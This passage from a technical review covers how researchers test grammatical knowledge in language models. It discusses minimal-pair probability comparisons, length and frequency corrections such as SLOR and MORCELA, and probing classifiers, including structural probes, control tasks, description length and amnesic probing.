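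P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m)

The sum is over all messages and both values of G. A message here includes the choice between equivalent wordings, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. Each message therefore has exactly one grammatical string. A string is ungrammatical if it is not the correct wording of any message.

Errors are rare in this model. The writer makes at least one with a small probability ε, and each further error again has probability ε. At each step there are K possible errors, which for simplicity are equally likely. If a string gets nearly all of its probability from a single message, this gives

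P(correct string) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(string with one particular error) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

Both sentences in a minimal pair express the same message, m. Dividing the probability of the grammatical sentence by that of the ungrammatical one therefore cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε, where K is the number of possible errors and ε is the rate at which writers make them. If there are 20 possible errors and writers make errors 1% of the time, the grammatical sentence is 20/0.01 = 2,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, whether the message is common or bizarre.

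If the messages differ, the ratio becomes

P(grammatical) / P(ungrammatical) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m₁)/P(m₂)

where m₁ is the message of the grammatical string and m₂ that of the ungrammatical one. If m₁ is 10,000 times rarer than m₂, the ratio is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and the ungrammatical string is five times as probable as the grammatical one. With invented probabilities for the two messages, and leaving out the factor of 0.99, the four strings compare as follows:

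| Message | Probability of the message | Correct string | String with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Rare | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In each row, the correct string is 2,000 times as probable as the incorrect one. Yet no single probability threshold separates correct from incorrect strings across the whole table, because any threshold low enough to accept the rare correct string also accepts the common string with an error. A model could therefore assign the correct string a higher probability in every minimal pair and still fail the test that Leivada and colleagues propose.

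Hu and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on the error model. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is no limit on their length, but their probabilities cannot sum to more than one. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences. So no threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings across a whole language, although one might work for a limited set of short sentences.

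Under the framework, well-formed sentences are more common in the training text partly because writers follow grammatical rules, and this difference in frequency is how a model could learn grammar. The key test is whether the model's preference for well-formed sentences extends to sentences unlike those in its training text. Katzir's distinction between probability and grammaticality still holds, but the framework offers a way to infer grammaticality from probability by comparing sentences that convey the same message.

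### The moon example and the assumptions

Choosing between "The" and "A", "moon" and "moons", and "emerge" and "emerges" gives eight strings. Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". In GPT-2 these three are more probable on average than the other five, but strings with "moon" also tend to be more probable than strings with "moons", so the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" gets a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

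"The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moons emerge", but also one error away from "The moon emerges", so its probability is about

(ε/K) × [P(the one moon) + P(several moons)]

With the numbers used above, "The moon emerge" would become more probable than "The moons emerge" once messages about the one moon were about 2,000 times as common as messages about several. Hu and colleagues count these two strings among the seven minimal pairs in their example because only one edit separates them. But their definition also requires the message behind the ungrammatical string to be nearly certain. A reader of "The moon emerge" would guess that the writer meant one moon, so on a strict reading of the definition the two strings are not a minimal pair.

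The derivation therefore has to assume that the messages one error away from the ungrammatical string are about as common, relative to the intended message, in every pair. It also has to assume that the grammatical string gets most of its probability from its own message. "Your welcome" is a well-formed phrase, but when it stands alone it is usually a misspelling of "You're welcome", so its frequency is a poor measure of how often people mean it literally.

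Errors must also be about equally likely for all messages. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with several nested clauses as a possible exception, because writers may get them wrong more often. A higher ε lowers the ratio, so a model could show a weaker preference in such sentences simply because it has learned how people write.

Finally, the derivation concerns the probabilities of text, so it applies to a model only if the model has learned them reasonably well. This is doubtful for very strange sentences. GPT-2 assigned "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" only eight times the probability of the same words in reverse, although the reversed sentence contains several errors. By the formula, two errors alone should lower the probability by a factor of 2,000², or 4 million. The figure of 2,000 is illustrative, and real ratios will vary widely.

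When a test pair is not truly minimal, the result depends on which sentence has the more common message. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model may give the second a higher probability even if it has learned the rule. They warn that loosely matched pairs can therefore make a model look worse than it is. By the same reasoning, such pairs can also make a model look better than it is, since one that has not learned the rule will pass whenever the grammatical sentence has the more common message.

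### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs from existing data sets. For English, they used the smallest GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For Chinese, they used a small GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, both trained on Chinese text.

If a sentence's probability depends heavily on its message, a probable grammatical sentence should have a relatively probable ungrammatical partner. The log-probabilities of the two sentences were strongly correlated in all five data sets. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, which the researchers measured by comparing vectors from a separate model. These results support the claim that content matters, but they are not evidence of grammatical knowledge, because a model that only counted word frequencies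 would also give similar scores to two sentences with nearly the same words.

The next prediction is that the difference in log-probability within a pair should be larger for errors that people rate as worse, because if the message cancels out, the remaining difference reflects the error. The test used 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs based on a syntax textbook. The researchers first removed the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in wording, such as an English pair that matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

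Differences in probability correlated with differences in ratings in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened for pairs that were less closely matched in meaning, as predicted. Chinese showed no clear trend, perhaps because the pairs varied less in how well they matched or because the vectors captured Chinese meanings less accurately. The correlation between differences is better evidence about grammar than the correlation within pairs, since word frequencies alone give little reason to expect worse errors to lower a sentence's probability more.

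The last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in matched pairs. The researchers pooled the sentences of five English data sets and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. This figure never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length or word frequency. In the matched pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

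The gap between 75% and 80% is not large, and the two figures come from somewhat different collections of sentences. The result shows that the poor thresholds Leivada and colleagues found are compatible with a clear preference for grammatical sentences in matched pairs. It cannot show that the models know any grammar, because a model with no grammar would also separate the pooled sentences poorly.

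Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models nearly always write grammatical sentences even though the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much. Their own framework suggests an explanation. If each message appears in its correct form 99% of the time (ε = 0.01), then 99% of what a model writes is grammatical. The overlap occurs only between different messages, because an ungrammatical version of a common message can be more probable than the correct form of a rare one.

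People can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which cannot be read off its raw probability. Hu and colleagues respond that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it. That justifies testing models on pairs of sentences, but leaves open whether a model has any information about the grammaticality of single sentences. Researchers may be able to find out with probes. Wang and colleagues report that their probe's scores correlate only moderately with sentence probability, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests probes on data in which grammaticality and probability no longer correlate.

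### Correcting for length and word frequency

Researchers who want to score single sentences usually try to remove the effects of length and rare words. Lau and colleagues favoured a correction called SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR(s) = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability in the model, u is the sum of the log-frequencies of its tokens, and ℓ is the number of tokens. A rare word lowers both p and u, so its rarity should cancel out.

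*What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) argues that this correction goes too far. Suppose "The herder milked the cow" and "The herder milked the yak" each have five tokens. "Yak" is rare in general but less surprising after "The herder milked the". With invented figures, p might be −30 for the cow sentence and −32 for the yak sentence, and u might be −40 and −44. SLOR is then 2.0 for the first and 2.4 for the second, so the second scores higher because it contains a rare word. Subtracting only half of u would give both sentences the same score.

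Their alternative, MORCELA, estimates the size of the corrections from human ratings:

MORCELA(s) = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

SLOR is the special case with β = 1 and γ = 0. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β and γ separately for each model in the Pythia and OPT families, which have up to 30 billion parameters, using ratings of 1,450 English sentences. They tested each fit on held-out sentences. In every model β was below 1 and γ above 0, so SLOR had overcorrected for both frequency and length. The best-fitting frequency correction was smaller for larger models, because they were better at predicting rare words from context.

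For Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.33 over raw log-probability and by up to 0.17 over SLOR. The reported gains imply a correlation of roughly 0.66, compared with 0.86 between two random halves of the human ratings. The scoring formula therefore accounted for part of the apparent difference between models and people, but a substantial gap remained.

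Style can also distort comparisons of sentence probability. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested models including Qwen3.5 on 282 minimal pairs about focus, the emphasis that affects what a word like "only" applies to. Sentence probabilities were clearly better than chance for every model. Asking directly for a judgment worked only with sufficiently large models, but with those it could be more reliable than probability when the sentences were unlike what the model would normally write.

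## Probing classifiers: reading a property from hidden states

The probability a model assigns to a single sentence doesn't reliably show whether the sentence is grammatical, but a probe may find that information in the model's hidden states. Researchers have also used probes to look for parts of speech, links between words, and the roles of people and things in an event.

### Training a probe

A researcher labels sentences for one property, saves a frozen model's hidden states for those sentences, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the hidden states. When a word or phrase spans several tokens, researchers often average the tokens' hidden states. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences held back from training.

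The classifier receives only the vectors. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, give the example "The Met is closing soon". "Met" could be the past tense of "meet", but the neighbouring words show that it is a noun. If a probe gets this right from the vector at "Met" alone, the vector should contain information from the context. However, if "Met" was always a noun in the probe's training data, the probe can get it right without that information.

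For two labels, the simplest probe is the logistic regression described earlier, P(plural | r) = σ(θ · r + b). With more labels, each label k has its own weights and constant, and softmax turns the scores θₖ · r + bₖ into probabilities, as it does for words in a cloze test. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | rᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct label of example i. These probes are called linear. A common alternative, the multilayer perceptron, puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the labels, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

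Early probes covered many properties. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, designed ten tasks to detect simple features of a whole sentence, such as the tense of its main clause. In 2019 Tenney and colleagues helped introduce edge probing, in which the classifier receives the vectors of one or two phrases and predicts a label for them. In "The shaman cured him with herbs", for example, it has to label the relation between "shaman" and "herbs" as user and instrument. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated seven edge probing tasks with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 that has two layers above its word vectors. Probes on the first layer scored from 75% on relations like the one above to 98% on parts of speech.

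### The mass-mean probe

An even simpler probe needs no iterative training. The researcher averages the vectors in each class and subtracts the class 0 mean from the class 1 mean, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. The probe assigns a new vector x to class 1 with probability σ(θ · x), so it chooses class 1 whenever θ · x is above zero.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions. Three grammatical sentences have the vectors (4, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 2). Three ungrammatical sentences have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), with a mean of (2, 3). The difference between the means is θ = (3, −1).

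The probe's boundary always passes through the point (0, 0), so the vectors must first be centred by subtracting the mean of all six, which is (3.5, 2.5). A new sentence at (4, 2) becomes (0.5, −0.5), and θ · x = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. A sentence at (3, 4) becomes (−0.5, 1.5), so θ · x = −3 and the probability that it is grammatical is about 0.05. Without centring, the probe would have classified all six original sentences as grammatical.

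*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* applied this probe to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The study used the vector at the final punctuation mark and centred full stops and question marks separately, so that the probe could not classify sentences by their punctuation. It fitted the probe on examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 groups of BLiMP. A probe succeeded on a group if it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. The share of groups on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for Qwen3-14B.

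Two checks make these results more convincing. Probes found no signal at the word just before the error, where the two sentences of a pair do not yet differ in grammaticality. The study also fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied only on probability should then have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. The hidden states therefore contain information about the grammaticality of single sentences beyond sentence probability. The signal is not purely grammatical, though, since probes fitted on one grammatical contrast succeeded on 11% of test sets about properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of grammatical test sets.

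### The structural probe

Grammar also concerns how words are connected, which linguists often draw as a dependency tree. Every word in the tree except the root is attached to one other word, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "was" is directly linked to "chef", six words earlier, because it was the chef who was out of food. "Store" comes right before "was" in the sentence but is four links away from it in the tree.

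Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain the whole tree. Their probe is a matrix B that maps each hidden state h to a new vector Bh. The squared distance between two mapped words should match their distance in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Training chooses the B that minimises the average error over all pairs of words, where |s| is the number of words in sentence s:

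Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and geometry suggests why. When three words are attached to the same word, each is one link from that central word and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, two points that are 1 from the centre and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the three links can be at right angles, and Pythagoras's theorem then gives the required squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 between any two of the outer words.

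To recover a tree from the predicted distances, a program connects all the words in the way that makes the total distance as small as possible. The attachment score is the percentage of links in the correct tree that this procedure finds, ignoring their direction. Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on newspaper sentences with trees annotated by linguists:

| Source of the tree | Attachment score |
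|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Untrained network on top of these word vectors | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The trees seem to take up only a small part of the hidden state. Mapping the vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers to more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results further. A similar probe for depth, a word's distance from the root, identified the root correctly in 90% of sentences with BERT-large and in 64% with the untrained network.

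Hewitt and Manning say that a deep network would almost certainly recover trees more accurately, but they kept their probe simple to test a specific claim about how the tree is stored. The blog post adds that a probe only shows whether a model encodes a property "in a manner extractable by my probe".

### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe can recover more than half of the links from the untrained network, which scores 59.8 despite having learned nothing about how words combine. The gap between trained and untrained networks is even smaller in some edge-probing tasks. When Voita and Titov replaced the parameters above ELMo's word vectors with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Much of a high score may therefore come from the word vectors and from what the probe learns during its own training.

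Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and labelled all its occurrences accordingly. "Walk" might always be an adverb, for instance. These labels follow no rule of English, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For the first layer of ELMo, Hewitt and Liang report:

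| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to keep a probe simple by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

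Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

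A selective probe is not always the best choice. On the task of finding which word each word is attached to, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on a random version of the task, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but was only 89.0% accurate on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simplest probes may be unable to extract some information about trees.

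In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task each word has only one label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They also see no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at memorising, since people have to memorise words to learn a language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when an untrained model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate what the probe has learned. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that memorisation could explain a score, not as evidence that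 the property is missing from the hidden states.

### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because it doesn't reflect how much effort the probe needed. They propose measuring the description length of the labels instead. This is the fewest bits Alice would need to send the labels to Bob if both had the hidden states but only she had the labels. The easier the labels are to predict from the hidden states, the fewer bits she needs.

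In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels. A good probe makes the next block cheap to send, because a label to which it assigns probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe after every block, and the total is

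L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, and the first 100 take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. If the property is easy to learn, the next 400 might take 0.5 bits each and the last 500 might take 0.2, for a total of 500 bits. If the probe needs more examples, the middle 400 might take 1.5 bits each, which raises the total to 900. Both probes are equally good by the end, so final accuracy would not show the difference.

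Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This makes sense because a random label depends only on the word, while a real part of speech can depend on the context. But the random labels took many more bits to send, since the probe had to learn them one word at a time.

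In a second version, variational coding, Alice sends the probe's parameters along with the labels, and training minimizes the total length of the message. This removes unnecessary units from the probe. On layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The method therefore finds a suitable probe size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to choose one by hand.

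Description length was also more stable than accuracy across probe designs. Voita and Titov tried ten designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

The method also separates trained from untrained networks, but the size of the gap varies by task. For labelling phrases, such as "something bigger or deeper" as a noun phrase, the online code was 570 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 1,081 with random parameters. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the lengths were 51 and 65 kilobits with the online code, and 50 and 55 with variational coding. Training appears to have made phrase structure much easier to learn from the hidden states, but coreference only a little easier.

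### A hidden state has no more information than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues take almost the opposite view of probe size. They define the aim of probing as measuring how much information a hidden state R contains about a property T, such as a part of speech. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average penalty on new data estimates this remaining uncertainty, but the estimate is too high on average because no probe is perfect. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this definition, it makes no sense to distinguish a probe that has learned the task from one that has found the information.

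With one further assumption, the same definition implies that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. Let S be the sentence. BERT computes its hidden states from S alone, and processing cannot add information about the property, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is plausible because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. In principle, someone could then recover the sentence from the hidden states, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), and the two quantities must be equal.

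Because BERT gives every sentence different vectors, its hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. So would the hidden states of an untrained network that did the same. An encrypted letter also contains all the grammar of the original, though nobody can see it without the key. We would therefore learn a fact about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

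Pimentel and colleagues also estimated the information in multilingual BERT for eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five languages, and the gain was always below 9% of the total uncertainty. It provided more information about the type of link between two words, such as subject or object, in all eleven languages, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

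BERT's 12% gain over fastText is larger than it sounds. In English, the uncertainty about the type of link was 4.48 bits at first, 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left. The results for parts of speech mostly show that few words are ambiguous, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what a model has learned about context.

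The main reply to the theorem is that information can be present without being easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers study ease of extraction. In their own experiments, BERT seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText did in six languages. In theory this is impossible, because the hidden state determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes could not extract everything from BERT's vectors with the training data they had, so an experiment meant to measure information partly measured ease of extraction.

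Description length is a better measure of how easily a probe can extract a property than the number of layers in the probe, because it reflects both the probe's complexity and the amount of data it needs. The number of layers is a poor measure because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough. Description length still depends on which kind of probe the researcher chooses.

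A probe's success therefore shows that this kind of probe can learn the property from the hidden states with this amount of data, which is a narrower claim than "the model encodes the property". If the same probe does much worse with word vectors or an untrained network, the model's training has made the property easier to extract. This could help the model's later layers, which also have limited means of extracting information, but a probe cannot show whether those layers use the property.

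### Test items that a probe can solve from memory

Ray Choudhury and Kalra blame much of the confusion on the test data. They checked 17 edge-probing data sets for test items that had also appeared in the training data with only one label. A probe could classify such items from memory, as in the "Met" example. By their count, these made up between 90% and 98% of test items in the three part-of-speech sets, 37% in a large coreference set and 3% in a set on relations such as the one between the shaman and the herbs.

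They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with untrained copies. Accuracy fell for both trained and untrained models, as it should if the probes had relied on memory, but in 11 of the 17 data sets it fell further for the untrained ones. In a task on dividing sentences into short phrases, for example, a linear probe lost 12% of its accuracy with BERT and 25% with the untrained copy. In four of the other six data sets, probes could solve only a small share of the items from memory, so removing that share made little difference.

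Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased data largely explain why untrained models often score nearly as well as trained ones. Without the biased items, even a simple probe shows a clear difference between trained and untrained models, with no need to measure description length. In two data sets on whether two words are linked in the tree, however, removing those items lowered accuracy slightly more for the trained models than for the untrained ones.

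### Distant words and nested clauses

Structural probes have a different weakness. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained them on BERT-large and on two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also used an extended version, the polar probe, which predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 constructed sentences.

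Accuracy fell quickly as the distance between linked words grew. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep inside the tree were also harder to find. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better on ordinary text than a baseline that used distances between the original hidden states, with no trained mapping. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes do not just detect familiar phrases.

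The probes even failed on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big". They tended to link the verb to both "keys" and the nearby "cabinet", which gives the wrong tree. The polar probe made more of these errors when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", whereas in agreement tests a noun of the other number is more misleading. This makes sense because "cat" could be the subject of "moves" but "cats" could not. In a few more encouraging examples from Hewitt's earlier blog post, the probe on BERT-large kept subjects and verbs close together despite several nouns in between, although the trees were not fully correct.

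It is unclear whether these errors come from the models or the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The model might also store the tree in a form that a linear map cannot recover, or might not represent it accurately. Until researchers can tell these explanations apart, a wrong tree from a probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Training probes on more sentences with distant links would be a good first step.

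### Holmes: 208 data sets and 59 models

Most probing studies cover few properties and few models. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 studies and found that researchers had tested BERT on 72% of all tasks, but had tried even the most popular task, parts of speech, on only 23% of models. Their benchmark, Holmes, combines 208 English data sets on 66 linguistic phenomena. They tested 59 models, including some with 70 billion parameters, by training a linear probe on the last layer for each data set and repeating the training five times.

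They also checked the probes with the methods described above. Scores varied little between repetitions. Selectivity averaged 0.31 out of a possible 1, but they measured it only for smaller models. On average, sending the labels took about half as many bits with a probe as without one.

The models scored higher on morphology (the structure of words) and syntax than on meaning, reasoning and the organisation of longer texts. Waldis and colleagues suggest that morphology and syntax depend more on nearby words, which models learn to predict very well. The difference in scores is hard to interpret because the data sets also vary in difficulty and number of labels. Comparisons between models on the same data are safer, and in these, larger models generally did better, with a marked improvement above about 0.5 billion parameters in the Pythia family and 1 billion in the T5 family.

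The type of model also mattered. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those like BERT that use the words on both sides of a given word won 52% of their comparisons with other models, while left-to-right models won 21%. Even Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters labelled the parts of speech of common words less consistently than BERT.

This does not necessarily mean that left-to-right models have learned less grammar. Their hidden state at a word contains nothing about the words that follow, which often help to determine its part of speech. Probing only the last layer may also put them at a disadvantage, because that layer is used to predict the next word rather than to describe the current one. The structural probe worked best in the middle layers of BERT, so a benchmark that uses only the last layer may miss information in other models too.

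Waldis and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, tuning raised a model's share of wins by 10 percentage points for morphology and 5 for syntax, but lowered it by 3 for meaning. The effect varied widely between models, and for morphology it ranged from a loss of 8 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to a gain of 41 in Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2.

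## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A network's hidden states can encode a property that does not help the network perform its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task for which the property was useless.

Ravichander and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one on 69,652 pairs selected because both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it find the answer. They trained the other on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Then they froze both networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

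For one of the recurrent designs, the probe was 82.8% accurate with the network that did not need tense for its task and 82.9% accurate with the one that did, where guessing would give 50%. The results were almost as close for the number of the subject (78.8% and 79.5%) and of the object (75.5% and 76.1%). Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both networks.

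Networks can even encode pure noise. In an artificial version of the task, a network classified whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate for networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks with spare capacity encode information that the task doesn't require.

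These networks were not language models. Tense and number do help to predict words, which is a reason to expect a language model to encode them. To test whether the model also uses them, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change a hidden state and check whether the predictions change too.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. The method starts from a trained linear probe with weights θ. The probe's answer depends on a hidden state h only through θ · h, so the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along θ:

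h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Suppose h is (4, 2) and θ is (3, −1). Then θ · h and ‖θ‖² are both 10, so h′ = (4, 2) − (3, −1) = (1, 3), and θ · h′ = 0. Every other hidden state treated this way also has a dot product of zero with θ, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

A new probe may still find the property along another direction. The researcher therefore trains a second probe on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If a property has many labels, each round removes one direction per label. After the last round, the model completes its computation with the changed vectors.

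An intervention like this combines two measures. The probe determines what to change, and a cloze or minimal-pair score shows whether the change affects the model's predictions. The result can be misleading if the probe has picked up a property that merely correlates with the intended one, or if the test items can be solved without using the intended property.

Removing anything from a hidden state could harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. With no words masked in the text, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before they removed any directions.

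| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link in the tree | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
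| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (below 0.1 in absolute value, p = 0.87). However, six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the number of directions removed varied widely. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing evidence, because probes found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did no harm.

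Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries but finish using them before the last layer. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy did fall, and it fell most when they removed them from the middle layers. An intervention at one layer therefore tests whether the model uses the information from that layer onwards.

The errors are also the kind we would expect from a model that has lost information about parts of speech. With the target word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

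### Number, clause boundaries and altered trees

Agreement is a good test case because a model cannot reliably choose the right verb form without information about the subject's number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues removed this information from BERT-base as it processed sentences from Wikipedia, and measured how often it still preferred the correct verb form. Removing the information from the subject noun lowered this rate only up to layer 8, and removing it from the gap lowered the rate only after layer 9. By then, the information had evidently moved from the noun to the gap.

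To trace how information from the subject reached the gap, they blocked attention, the mechanism that brings information from other positions into a word's vector. Preventing the gap from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Preventing all words from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reached the gap through other words.

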